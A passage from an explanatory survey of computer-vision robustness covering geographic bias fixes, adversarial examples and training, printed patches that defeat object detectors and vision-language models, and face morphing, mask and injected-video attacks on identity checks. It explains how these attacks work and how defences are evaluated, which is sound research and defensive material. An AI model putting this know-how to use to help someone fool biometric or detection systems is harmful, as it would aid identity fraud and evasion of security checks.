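More varied training pictures have helped most. Ramaswamy and colleagues replaced over three-quarters of a set of ImageNet training pictures with pictures from GeoDE, keeping the total number the same. Accuracy on other GeoDE pictures rose from 62.7 to 86.7 per cent for Africa and from 69.9 to 90.0 per cent for Europe. Some of that gain arose because the training and test pictures shared a style of photography. On 13 kinds of object from Dollar Street, without that shared style, average accuracy rose from 60 to 69 per cent.

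A developer can also retrain only a network's last layer, which produces the class scores. Richards and colleagues did this with Dollar Street pictures. The table compares the gap between Europe and Africa before and after each remedy.

| Remedy | Test | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeoDE pictures in training | GeoDE | 7.2 points | 3.3 points |
| Last layer retrained on Dollar Street | Dollar Street | 17.1 points | 5.5 points |
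| Last layer retrained on Dollar Street | GeoDE | 4.9 points | 1.6 points |
| Country named in the prompt | Dollar Street | 17.4 points | 14.3 points |

Retraining the last layer also raised average accuracy on Dollar Street from 23 to 77 per cent, but much of the gain must come from the network learning the collection's own labels, which replaced ill-fitting ones like "toyshop". The GeoDE result is more convincing, because the network had not trained on any GeoDE pictures. It suggests that the earlier layers already captured much of the information needed to recognise these objects.

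Reweighting is a cheaper option when a training set already contains a few pictures from the neglected group. If each of the 50 cows away from grass counts 19 times, together they carry as much weight as the 950 on grass. The grass rule then scores 50 per cent and the shape rule still scores 90, so training favours shape. DeVries and colleagues suggested sampling pictures by region in this way but did not test it. Wang and colleagues did something similar with language, raising seven rare languages from a combined 0.8 per cent of the data to 1 per cent each. This improved results in those languages and on tests of cultural diversity, with a slight loss in common languages. By contrast, filtering web pictures for quality, a common practice, improved results on ImageNet-style tests but worsened them on culturally diverse ones.

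Users of a vision-language model can change its prompts without retraining it. In *Incorporating Geo-Diverse Knowledge into Prompting for Increased Geographical Robustness in Object Recognition*, Buettner, Malakouti and colleagues (2024) added the country to CLIP's prompts, as in "a photo of a stove in Burundi". Across three versions of CLIP, this raised accuracy on African pictures by 1.5 to 5.4 points, while accuracy on European pictures changed by between −1.6 and +1.5 points. For the version in the table, accuracy on African pictures rose from 46.9 to 49.6 per cent. Adding a language model's description of how the object looks in that country raised this to 50.8 per cent and also improved accuracy on European pictures. The user has to know where the picture comes from, and a large gap remains.

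Describing an object's purpose helps when its usual label does not fit. When Nwatu and colleagues replaced object names with descriptions of purpose, such as "an object that provides a place to sleep" for "bed", the typical gap between richer and poorer homes shrank by 6 points with CLIP and 11 with the newer SigLIP 2. But with these descriptions, CLIP found fewer of the right pictures overall. For example, a search for an object that cleans dishes returned plates and cutlery. Searching by both name and purpose returned many more of the right pictures from poorer homes and slightly fewer from richer ones.

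## Small deliberate changes that alter what a model sees

Someone can deliberately make an image classifier fail by changing a photograph so slightly that most people would not notice. Ordinary classifiers get nearly every picture wrong after such changes. The best classifiers built to resist these changes correctly name about 75 per cent of altered pictures on a simple ten-class test and 71 per cent on ImageNet, but they are less accurate than ordinary classifiers on unaltered pictures.

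### How tiny changes add up

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a model gets it wrong. Researchers usually limit how far each number in the picture may move, then search within that limit for the change that does the most damage. In symbols, the attacker looks for the change δ that achieves

max L(f(x + δ), y), with every entry of δ between −ε and +ε

where x is the picture, y is its correct label, f is the network, L is the error that training tries to reduce, and ε is the limit. Each number in a standard picture runs from 0 to 255, so a limit of 4/255 lets it move by up to four steps. An attacker who has the network's weights can calculate how the error responds to each number in the picture, much as training calculates how it responds to each weight.

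*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, shows why so small a change can be enough. Suppose that a class's score is just a weighted sum of the numbers in the picture. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of them. If the weights have an average size of 0.01, and the attacker moves every number by 4/255 in whichever direction lowers the score, the score falls by

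150,528 × 0.01 × 4/255 ≈ 24.

In the earlier softmax example, "dog" won easily with a lead of two points, so a shift of 24 would overturn almost any decision. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by only about 0.06. A network can therefore handle faint camera noise but still fail on an equally faint deliberate change.

### Two explanations

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that real networks, though not weighted sums, behave almost like them near any given picture, so small changes to many pixels add up in the same way. In support, they pointed out that softmax regression, a simple classifier that does use weighted sums, is also vulnerable. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports further support from controlled experiments, but also cites evidence that some linear classifiers are not vulnerable.

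*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the theory more directly and found evidence against it. It traced exactly how a network's output changes along the straight line from a picture to its altered version. If the network were linear there, the output would change at a constant rate. Instead, the rate kept changing, and did so more often than along lines in random directions. This rules out strict linearity, but the small changes could still add up as the theory describes, since many small bends can leave a steady overall slope.

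Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that networks rely on patterns that predict the label but are too faint and easily disturbed for people to use. Two experiments support this. In one, the researchers altered pictures so that a network misidentified them, taking a dog for a cat, for example, and then labelled each picture with the network's wrong answer. A person would call nearly all of those labels mistakes. Yet a new network trained only on these pictures did well on ordinary photographs, so the alterations must have carried real information about cats. In the other, they rebuilt the training pictures to keep only the patterns that are harder to disturb. A network trained on them in the ordinary way became partly resistant to alterations designed to fool it.

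*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes how useful the fragile patterns are. It argues that if they were as useful as ordinary patterns, a network should be able to learn a good general description of images from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) adds that some adversarial examples do not use these patterns at all and instead exploit blind spots in one network's weights.

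The two explanations are compatible. The number of pixels explains why small changes can have a large effect, and the fragile patterns explain why many of the harmful changes are not arbitrary. The frequency of each kind of weakness matters in practice because a developer could repair a blind spot without losing anything, but a network that stops using a predictive pattern should become less accurate.

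### Training on the attacks

The main defence is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the network throughout its training. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write it as a min-max problem:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

where θ stands for the network's weights. The inner part finds a damaging change for each training picture. The outer part adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the altered pictures. The inner search never finds the exact maximum, so developers approximate it with a few small steps. With ten steps, a common choice, each round of training costs about nine times as much as usual.

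Hardened networks also make more mistakes on ordinary pictures. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 of them with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. On average, the hardened networks' accuracy was 7.6 percentage points lower on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, and 17.5 points lower on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. On ImageNet it was 8.5 points lower. The ImageNet figure is the most reliable because Bunzel matched every hardened network there with an ordinary one of exactly the same design. For about half of the 186 networks, Bunzel had to use a similar design instead.

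Vision-language models are just as vulnerable. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) attacked CLIP with pixel changes limited to 4/255 of the full range, and its accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.6 per cent to zero. Earlier researchers had hardened CLIP by briefly retraining it on ImageNet, and the best of those versions was 42.5 per cent accurate under attack. Wang and colleagues instead trained a new model of the same type from scratch, attacking it throughout training. It scored 74.8 per cent on unaltered pictures and 60.0 per cent under attack.

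The loss of accuracy was larger on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs selected because an older network failed on them. The new model scored 46.1 per cent and the original CLIP 77.5 per cent. The two models differ in size and training data, so hardening may not have caused the whole difference.

### Why many defences failed

Most attacks calculate the gradient, which is how the model's error changes with each pixel value, and then shift each value in the direction that raises the error. A defence can therefore seem to work merely because it hides the gradient, a problem researchers call gradient masking. If the defence adds randomness or rounds off small differences inside the network, the calculated gradient may be zero or misleading. The attack then fails, although harmful changes still exist and a better search would find them.

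*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) examines a defence that combined a network's internal results from noisy versions of the picture at several resolutions. The defence appeared to keep 62 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack, but attacks designed around its randomness cut that to 11 per cent. The 11 per cent comes from a corrected version of the evaluation, because the first version contained a bug that allowed changes ten times larger than the limit.

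Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) set up *RobustBench*, a public ranking of models, to make such overestimates rarer. Within each dataset, every model is tested on the same pictures with the same limit on changes, which is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. The attack is AutoAttack, which combines four methods and needs no tuning for each defence. One of the four uses only the model's outputs, so hiding the slope does not stop it. For almost every defence, AutoAttack produced lower accuracy than originally reported. Because developers could learn to beat AutoAttack in particular, the ranking also accepts results from attacks tailored to one model.

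Ordinary networks have almost no resistance to it. According to *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), nearly all of them fall below 10 per cent accuracy.

### The best scores so far

The highest scores under AutoAttack come from three projects. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a large network on hundreds of millions of computer-generated pictures in the style of CIFAR-10. In *MeanSparse*, Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) took networks that others had already hardened and added a step that removes small variations in their internal signals. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a network with a billion weights on more than a billion web pictures for AdvXL, described in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*.

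| Test | Hardened network | Unaltered pictures | Under AutoAttack | Best ordinary network, unaltered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.7% | 73.7% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | MeanSparse | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| ImageNet | MeanSparse | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |
| ImageNet | AdvXL | 83.9% | 71.0% | 91.0% |

Sources disagree about which network best resists these changes on CIFAR-10. Bunzel ranks MeanSparse first, while *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks the network by Bartoldson and colleagues first. MeanSparse also adds a step that ignores variation within a certain range, which leaves an attack no slope to follow there. Some of its 1.6-point gain could therefore come from making harmful changes harder to find rather than from real resistance to them.

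In September 2026, *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* reported a higher figure, 76.6 per cent on CIFAR-10, for a randomised defence that needs no adversarial training. The defence was tested against a version of AutoAttack made for randomised models, so the figure does not belong in the same ranking. Given what happened to the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" defence, this defence also needs testing by attackers who design their methods around it.

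### Whether more computing would close the gap

Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of eight sizes using 5 million to 100 million generated pictures of varying quality, and fitted curves to the results. The curves predict that accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 will rise slowly and level off near 90 per cent, even with unlimited data of perfect quality. Getting close to that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips of 2024. Their own best network took a little over 10²¹ operations.

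Matching a network's size to the amount of training data can replace some of that computing. The curves indicated that the previous record-holder was too large for its training data. A network less than a third of its size scored about one point higher with the same amount of computing.

The ImageNet evidence is more encouraging. In the AdvXL experiments, accuracy under a somewhat weaker attack rose from 52.5 to 68.2 per cent as computing increased about 77-fold. That is roughly 2.5 points per doubling, with no sign of levelling off. Accuracy on unaltered pictures also rose, from 73.0 to 83.3 per cent. Network size, the amount of data and training length all increased together, so it is hard to say which mattered most. The results do not contradict the CIFAR-10 forecast, because the ceiling it predicts is also far beyond anything researchers have trained.

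Computing alone will therefore probably not solve the CIFAR-10 test at any realistic price. On ImageNet nobody has found the limit yet.

### A guarantee instead of a test

AutoAttack can show that a defence fails, but it cannot prove that no stronger attack exists. RobustBench refers readers to other sources for defences that come with such a proof. Randomised smoothing is the best-known of these methods for large networks.

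The software makes many copies of the picture, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. A small change to the original picture barely alters the overall collection of noisy copies, so it can shift only a limited share of the votes. If the leading class would win a share p of the votes, and σ is the strength of the noise, the answer cannot change as long as the total length of the alteration is below

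R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

R is the certified radius. Length means the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved a slightly more general form in 2019. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, noise of strength 0.5 and 90 per cent of the votes, R is 0.5 × 1.28, or 0.64.

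No attack of that length can succeed, but 0.64 is a small radius. Moving all 150,528 numbers in a picture by 4/255 gives a total length of about 6.1, nearly ten times as much. Spread evenly over the picture, a length of 0.64 would move each number by less than half a step out of 255. More votes increase the radius only a little. Even if all of 100,000 noisy copies agreed, R would be only about 1.9, because a sample of that size cannot show that p is exactly one. Stronger noise increases the radius but hides the object, so accuracy falls. The software also has to classify every picture thousands of times.

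### Whether people are swayed too

Bartoldson and colleagues investigated why their curves levelled off at 90 per cent. Three members of the team tried to name the 2,629 altered pictures, out of 10,000, that their best network had got wrong, and they often got them wrong too. Assuming they would have named all the other pictures correctly, their average accuracy would be 90.5 per cent, almost exactly the predicted ceiling.

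The researchers judged 727 of the pictures invalid because the original label no longer fitted. In some, the attack had left no recognisable object. In 39 per cent of the invalid pictures, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, because the object, such as a horse, now looked like something else. Without the invalid pictures, the network's score rises from 73.7 to 79.5 per cent and the people's to 96.5 per cent. These figures are rough because there were only three viewers, all from the research team, but they show that part of the gap to 100 per cent comes from invalid pictures in the test.

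Small changes can also affect how people see pictures larger than those in CIFAR-10, which are tiny and therefore easy to spoil. In 2018, Elsayed and colleagues altered pictures of cats so that people took them for dogs, but this worked only when viewers had very little time. In 2023, Veerabadran and colleagues tested for an effect short of an outright mistake. They showed people two altered versions of a picture and asked which looked more like, for example, a cat. People chose the version altered towards "cat" slightly more often than chance. Gaziv and colleagues found in the same year that small changes can mislead people outright if the attacker designs them to fool a hardened network.

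Networks hardened against such changes do not necessarily classify pictures as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 pictures, each designed so that two hardened networks gave different answers, such as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two answers. Each of the four networks tested matched an individual's choice about half the time, while the majority choice of the other people matched it about 86 per cent of the time.

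The networks' average agreement with people had to be 50 per cent, because the two networks always disagreed and a person had to agree with exactly one of them. The figure is therefore weaker evidence against the networks than it looks, though it does show that none of the four was clearly closer to people than the rest. Seventeen other hardened networks, which played no part in making the pictures, provide a fairer measure. They agreed with individual people 67 per cent of the time, while people agreed with one another 81 per cent of the time. People and networks therefore share some sensitivities, but making a network hard to fool does not make it judge pictures as people do.

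### Patches on clothes and stickers on signs

An attacker in the street cannot adjust every pixel that a camera records, but can use a patch, which changes a small area as much as the attacker likes. The designer optimises the patch over many photographs, angles and light levels so that it works on new scenes. In 2017 Brown and colleagues printed a sticker that made a classifier label a banana "toaster". In 2019 Thys and colleagues used a printed board to make a detector miss the person holding it.

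In the best-known road sign experiment, from 2018, Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers designed to fool a particular classifier on a real stop sign. The classifier labelled the sign a speed limit sign in every laboratory picture and in 84.8 per cent of video frames from a moving car. A complete driving system would also have maps, other sensors and many frames to compare, so the experiment does not measure how often a car would fail to stop.

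*A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness in the Edge VLM Era* (Liang, Luo and Yuan, October 2026) compared six object detectors with five vision-language models small enough to run on a device. Each model had to draw a box around the only person in a photograph. The researchers used full access to each model's weights to design a separate patch for it, then digitally placed the patch over the middle of the person's body, leaving the head and limbs visible. Covering someone's chest can cause a failure by itself, so they counted only pictures in which the model still found the person behind a plain grey square.

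The Waymo pictures are street scenes taken from a moving vehicle, and the researchers had not used them in designing the patches. The patches defeated the detectors in 18 to 78 per cent of these pictures and the vision-language models in 9 to 58 per cent, so replacing a detector with a vision-language model does not in itself protect against such patches. The models also failed in different ways, as these five examples show.

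| Model | Everyday photographs: no box | Everyday photographs: wrong box | Waymo: no box | Waymo: wrong box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s (detector) | 72.8% | 5.5% | 81.5% | 4.6% |
| GDINO-Tiny (detector) | 49.4% | 14.2% | 8.8% | 53.3% |
| InternVL3-2B (vision-language) | 56.7% | 1.0% | 4.6% | 30.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B (vision-language) | 0.0% | 20.1% | 0.0% | 39.7% |
| MiniCPM-V 4.6 (vision-language) | 0.7% | 8.5% | 0.0% | 9.6% |

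The way a model reports boxes explains much of how a patch affects it. InternVL3 starts its answer with a special marker when it will draw a box, so a patch that makes the marker unlikely removes the box. Qwen3-VL always writes coordinates as ordinary text, so the patch can only move the box. On the Waymo scenes, InternVL3 failed less often overall, but most of its failures were now misplaced boxes.

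Liang and colleagues consider a wrong bounding box more dangerous than a missing one, because the rest of the system receives an answer that looks normal. That is true for a robot following a person already known to be there. For a car, however, a missing box looks the same as an empty road, so both failures are dangerous.

Two of the results need caution. InternVL3 found only 28 per cent of the people in the Waymo scenes even without a patch, so its figures there cover a small and easy subset. MiniCPM-V looked the most resistant on everyday photographs, but its failure rate with the same patch rose from 9 to as much as 43 per cent when the researchers reworded the request. The researchers did not print any of the patches, and printed ones would have to work on creased cloth and in changing light.

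### Whether worst-case attacks matter in ordinary use

A network's score under AutoAttack is a poor guide to its accuracy in bad weather or with dusty or cheap cameras, because AutoAttack searches for the most harmful change to an image, while these conditions alter images without such a search. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) also questions how realistic the attack is, arguing that changes of 8/255 are so strong that even simple software can detect nearly all of them. An attacker who knows about the detector could try to fool it as well, but that makes the attack harder.

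Attackers often lack the model's weights, and a patch made for one model may not work on another. Some of Liang and colleagues' photographs showed people wearing shirts with patches designed against older detectors. Each of the 11 models still detected at least 95 per cent of those people. Freely downloadable models are more vulnerable because anyone can design an attack against the exact weights in use.

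Whether hardening is worthwhile depends mainly on what share of pictures have been tampered with. Suppose the best ordinary ImageNet network gets every attacked picture wrong. AdvXL's accuracy is 7.1 points lower than that network's on untouched pictures and 71 points higher on attacked ones, so it makes fewer mistakes overall only if more than about 9 per cent of pictures are attacked. Few photo libraries or factories would come near that share. If one mistake on an attacked picture does as much harm as 100 ordinary mistakes, as it might in a filter for illegal images or at a gate that checks faces, the break-even point drops to about one picture in 1,000.

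## Disguises, blended photographs and fake faces

An attacker can deceive a face recognition system with a mask, a photograph held up to the camera or a doctored passport picture, without having to calculate changes to pixels. In tests, the best detectors catch nearly all silicone masks and printed photographs. A leading detector still misses more than a quarter of morphs, which are photographs blended from two or more people's faces. Most professionals who check identity documents are also poor at spotting morphs.

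| Attacker's aim | What the system receives | Why the score misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonate someone | A picture, mask or synthetic video of that person | The image really does resemble the person, who is not there |
| Avoid recognition | A covered or altered face | The embedding has moved away from the person's stored photographs |
| Share one document | A real face, compared with a blended passport photograph | The passport photograph resembles both people |

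A stricter match threshold does little to stop someone using a good picture of the right person, and it makes recognition easier to avoid. Operators therefore add separate software to detect deception.

### How one photograph can match two people

*Face morphing attacks* describes the typical passport fraud. Somebody with a clean record applies for a passport using a photograph that blends their own face with that of an accomplice who is barred from travelling. The passport is genuine, and either person may be able to use it.

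The geometry of embeddings explains why. Suppose the two people's embeddings are at right angles, so their similarity is 0. A point halfway between them is 45° from each, a similarity of 0.71. In general, if the two people have similarity s, the halfway point's similarity to each of them is

√[(1 + s) / 2]

If two people look somewhat alike, with s at 0.3, the blend's similarity to each is 0.81. A new photograph taken at the border will differ from earlier ones. If its embedding lies 40° from the person's usual one, in a direction unrelated to the blend, the similarity of 0.71 for s at 0 falls to about 0.54. That is just above 0.53, the threshold for one false match in a million in Dai and colleagues' corrected test. Real morphs do not land exactly halfway, so one person may match better than the other.

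A similarity threshold of 0.6 would reject this morph and still accept two good photographs of one person that score 0.77, but it would also reject genuine travellers whose photographs are blurred or old. Ngan and Grother (2025), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B*, therefore treat an unusually low score between a traveller and their passport photograph as a reason to investigate, not as proof of morphing.

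### Better recognition has not solved the problem

NIST's *FATE MORPH* evaluation measures the share of morphs, photographs that blend two people's faces, that match both people at a false match rate of one in 10,000. NIST's Mei Ngan presented the latest results in May 2026, as reported in Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection*. The most accurate recognition algorithms are still highly susceptible to morphs. Over seven years, five leading developers, including Idemia and Neurotechnology, greatly reduced their miss rates on ordinary photographs, but their vulnerability to morphs fell little, if at all.

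Greater accuracy may plausibly make software more vulnerable to morphs, though this does not prove it. Accurate software gives two pictures of the same person a high score even when they were taken ten years apart, and the same tolerance may help a morph to match. Less accurate software might reject the morph, but it would also reject many genuine travellers. Ngan hopes that developers who teach their software to tell twins apart will also solve the morphing problem, since both tasks depend on small differences between very similar faces.

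### Detectors and unfamiliar morphs

A single-image detector examines only the suspect photograph, looking for flaws such as a doubled edge around the iris. A two-image detector also uses a trusted photograph, such as one taken at a border gate. The table shows how both kinds have done in NIST's tests. The 2019 figures come from NIST's slides and the 2020 figures from *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4* (Ngan, Grother and colleagues, 2020).

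| Date | Detectors | Genuine photographs flagged | Morphs missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | All four tested on one set of 323 morphs | 1% | 100% |
| July 2020 | Single-image detectors, with one exception | 1% | over 88% |
| July 2020 | Best two-image detector, on six sets of morphs | 10% | 16% or less |
| May 2026 | A leading two-image detector | 1% | about 28% |

The sets of morphs differed, so the table gives only a rough idea of progress. The exception in 2020 was a detector from the University of Bologna, which missed 5 per cent of morphs made with the university's own method. On other morphs it did about as badly as the other detectors.

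This pattern comes from training. A detector can learn to rely on the traces left by one blending program, just as the classifier described earlier learned to identify cows by the grass. A new program leaves different traces, and NIST has recently added morphs from two newer image generators to its test. Ngan and Grother report that single-image detectors often do very poorly on types of morph they were not trained on. Two-image detectors are more consistent because they mostly compare identities, and a morph contains part of another person's face whichever program made it.

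Printing and scanning a photograph, a normal step in many postal passport applications, also removes or hides the traces. In 2020, most detectors flagged most scanned photographs, including genuine ones. *Printed and Scanned* (2026) finds that single-image detectors are still fragile under these conditions.

False alarms matter because morphs are probably rare. Nobody knows how rare, but investigators have found cases in Slovenia, and activists in Germany obtained a passport with a blended picture. If one traveller in 10,000 carried a morph, the leading detector of 2026 would catch about 72 of the 100 morphs among a million travellers and wrongly flag about 10,000 genuine passports. NIST's current ranking uses a stricter limit of three false alarms per 1,000 genuine photographs, which would still mean about 3,000 false alarms among those travellers. Ngan suggests that agencies first run detectors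 in the background and investigate the flagged cases later.

### How well people spot morphs

In *Analyzing Human Observer Ability in Morphing Attack Detection*, Godage, Løvåsdal and colleagues (2022) tested 469 professionals from more than 40 countries on detecting morphs, many of which had been retouched by hand. Each person's score was the average of the share of morphs they caught and the share of genuine photographs they accepted, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

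| Group | With a trusted photograph | Suspect photograph alone |
|---|---|---|
| Face comparison experts | 73% | 65% |
| Second-line document examiners | 69% | 63% |
| Passport and visa case handlers | 63% | 57% |
| All professionals | 64% | 59% |
| Students | 57% | not tested |

Border guards are listed at 65 and 55 per cent, but the "other" category has the same two figures. The overall averages do not fit both rows, so at least one row is probably a mistake. Individual scores with a trusted photograph ranged from 20 to 99.5 per cent. People with longer training in comparing faces or examining documents did not do significantly better. The four automated detectors in the study were more accurate than the people. The leading detector of 2026 would score about 86 per cent on the same scale, though it was tested on different morphs.

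Training aimed specifically at morphs may help more. *Detecting morphed passport photos* (Robertson, Mungall and colleagues, 2018) found that people can improve with training, but the morphs it used had not been retouched. It is easy to teach people to spot visible flaws, but a careful forger removes them. Biometric Update's article on the May 2026 workshop, *Biometric face morph attack detection breakthroughs offer border security hope*, is less encouraging about training for border guards.

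### Photographs, screens and masks

A presentation attack puts a misleading object or an altered face in front of the camera. Passive detectors check the picture or video for signs of this, while active ones prompt the user for an action, such as blinking or turning their head.

*Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) tested 82 passive algorithms from 45 developers on about 20,000 attacks and 21,000 genuine presentations. It tested all 82 on detecting impersonation and 27 of them also on detecting people avoiding recognition. The table gives the lowest share of attacks that any algorithm missed while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of genuine presentations.

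| Attack | Impersonation | Avoiding recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible silicone mask | 0% | 5% |
| Printed photograph or tablet, edges visible | 0% | 0.9% |
| Printed photograph or tablet, edges not visible | 0.5% | 6% |
| Undisclosed type 7 | 1.2% | 14% |
| Undisclosed type 1 | 7% | 13% |
| Undisclosed type 4 | 13% | 62% |

NIST named only the attacks that several developers could detect well. The results for silicone masks come from 207 pictures, so a true miss rate of about 1 per cent could easily have appeared as zero. The best algorithm varied from row to row, and most of the 82 did much worse than these figures. Combining the scores of four good algorithms worked better than the best single algorithm on every type of impersonation, probably because the four made different mistakes.

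The higher miss rates in the last column may partly reflect the smaller number of entries. Evasion may also be inherently harder to detect, because an impostor's embedding has to land near that of one particular person, while someone avoiding recognition can move away from their own in almost any direction. Some disguises are obvious, though, and the best algorithms flagged all 1,209 pictures of people in protective face masks. An officer at a staffed gate can then ask the person to remove the mask, but this isn't possible with a street camera alone.

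Patterned accessories are a subtler disguise. In 2016 Sharif and colleagues printed spectacle frames with patterns designed to fool particular networks. One network, which chose from a list of ten people, labelled a man wearing such glasses as the actress Milla Jovovich in about 88 per cent of pictures, although another attempted impersonation worked only about 16 per cent of the time. A network that picks from so short a list is easier to fool than a system that compares embeddings and applies a strict threshold. In 2019 Komkov and Petiushko tested an embedding network, ArcFace, and found that a printed sticker on a hat lowered the wearer's similarity to their own photographs. In both experiments the designers had full access to the network, so the results are a poor guide to how often such accessories would fool commercial software.

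### Tests with phones and volunteers

The US Department of Homeland Security tests products that people use to prove their identity remotely, for example when opening a bank account. Its first test involved 660 people and more than 1,200 attacks, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment*. Two of the six active systems and two of the 15 passive ones stopped every attack. The median system missed 2 per cent of attacks with screens and printouts, but the worst missed 88 per cent. Active systems also rejected genuine users more often. The median one accepted only 85 per cent of them, and errors were about twice as common among people over 45 as among younger adults.

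*RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* (Biometric Update, March 2026) reports a newer test of six active and 12 passive systems. Three active systems but only one passive system met the department's minimum standard for stopping attacks. That passive system, from Paravision, missed 1.7 per cent of attacks, rejected under 0.5 per cent of genuine users and took about two seconds. Idemia's active system missed 3.3 per cent of attacks, rejected 4.8 per cent of genuine users and took 23 seconds. Another active system stopped every attack but rejected about 6 per cent of genuine users. The best passive detection is therefore no longer clearly weaker than active detection, but buyers cannot assume that a typical passive product is as good.

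Repeated attempts raise an attacker's chance of getting past a system, even one with a low miss rate. If attempts were independent, an attacker who tried ten times against a system that misses 1.7 per cent of attacks would have a 16 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, so services need to limit retries.

Genuine users also face worse conditions at home than in most tests. In *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026) photographed 634 volunteers with three phone models and ran the pictures through nine passive products. The developers had set their products to reject about 1 per cent of genuine users.

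| Conditions | Products rejecting under 3% on every phone | Predicted rejection rate, typical product |
|---|---|---|
| Office light, staff guiding the user | 7 of 9 | 1.4% |
| Office light, automatic capture | 4 of 9 | 2.8% |
| Low light, staff guiding the user | 1 of 9 | 5.4% |

One product rejected almost nobody in office light, but in low light it rejected 66 per cent of people photographed with an iPhone 14 and 4 per cent of those photographed with a Samsung Galaxy S22. The study included no attacks, so it does not show whether poor light also helps impostors. But a bank that makes the detector less strict to avoid rejecting customers will let more attacks through.

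### Injected video

In an injection attack, the attacker replaces the camera's output with a digital image or video, such as a synthetic video of the account holder's face. The similarity score can be high for the same reason as with a printed photograph, but a presentation-attack detector has no paper edge, screen or mask to find. If software can generate the face in real time, the video might also show it blinking or turning on request.

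Ngan, Grother and Hom warned that an app on a personal device cannot readily distinguish a virtual camera from a real one, but they did not test injection attacks. The Homeland Security results also cover presentation attacks, not injection. A product's low error rate against masks and screens is therefore no evidence that it can stop injected video. A service needs to check where the video came from as well as what it shows. Ngan and Grother recommend secure apps with specific defences against injection.

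### What supervised capture changes

When a trusted official takes the photograph and sends it directly to the passport agency, the applicant has no chance to submit a morph or inject a video. The official can also notice a printed picture or a tablet in front of the camera. This should work against new blending programs too, because it does not depend on recognising the traces of a particular attack. Ngan and Grother call keeping morphs out this way one of the most effective defences. They consider unattended photo booths less trustworthy, since somebody could hold a screen up to the camera, and recommend that booths include presentation-attack detection.

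Supervision costs money and may require applicants to travel far, although certified photographers at post offices or town halls can shorten the trip. It also doesn't prevent every human error. People vary widely in their ability to spot very realistic masks, as *Individual differences in face perception and person recognition* notes. An official may also fail to notice that an applicant is using somebody else's identity, and White and colleagues found that passport officers often make this mistake.

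Checks against other records can catch some of these cases. At renewal, an agency can search its gallery with the new photograph, and high scores for two different people may reveal a morph. At the border, fingerprints or iris scans stored in the passport can show whether the traveller is the person who enrolled. These checks will still be useful after an agency introduces supervised capture, because people can keep using passports it has already issued with morphed photographs until they expire.

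## Differences in face recognition errors between groups of people

Face recognition makes more mistakes with some groups of people than with others, a difference researchers call a demographic differential. Most software wrongly matches two strangers more often if both are women, if both are of African or Asian origin, or if both are very young or very old. NIST has often found false match rates 10 to more than 100 times as high in one group as in another, while miss rates usually differ by less than a factor of three. Some current software has much smaller differentials, and in a British test on good photographs one algorithm made no errors for any group.

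### How one threshold gives unequal error rates

A system normally applies the same threshold to everyone, because it usually cannot adjust to the person in the picture. If pairs of strangers in one group tend to get higher similarity scores than pairs of strangers in another, more of that group's pairs will reach the threshold.

Suppose that the scores between strangers follow a bell curve in each of two groups, with the same standard deviation σ. A group's false match rate is the share of its curve at or above the threshold T:

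FMR = 1 − Φ((T − μ) / σ)

where μ is the group's average score and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. To give group A a rate of one in a million, T has to be 4.75σ above that group's average. If group B's average is half a standard deviation higher, T is only 4.25σ above it, and group B's rate is about ten in a million.

| Group A's FMR | Group B's FMR, scores 0.5σ higher | Group B's FMR, scores 1σ higher |
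|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 3.4 times as high | 9.2 times as high |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6.4 times as high | 33 times as high |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10.5 times as high | 87 times as high |

A stricter threshold reduces false matches in both groups but increases the ratio between them. A ratio quoted without its threshold is therefore a poor guide to how many people the software will wrongly match. The figures in the table only illustrate the mechanism, because real scores do not follow exact bell curves.

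### Why misses follow a different pattern

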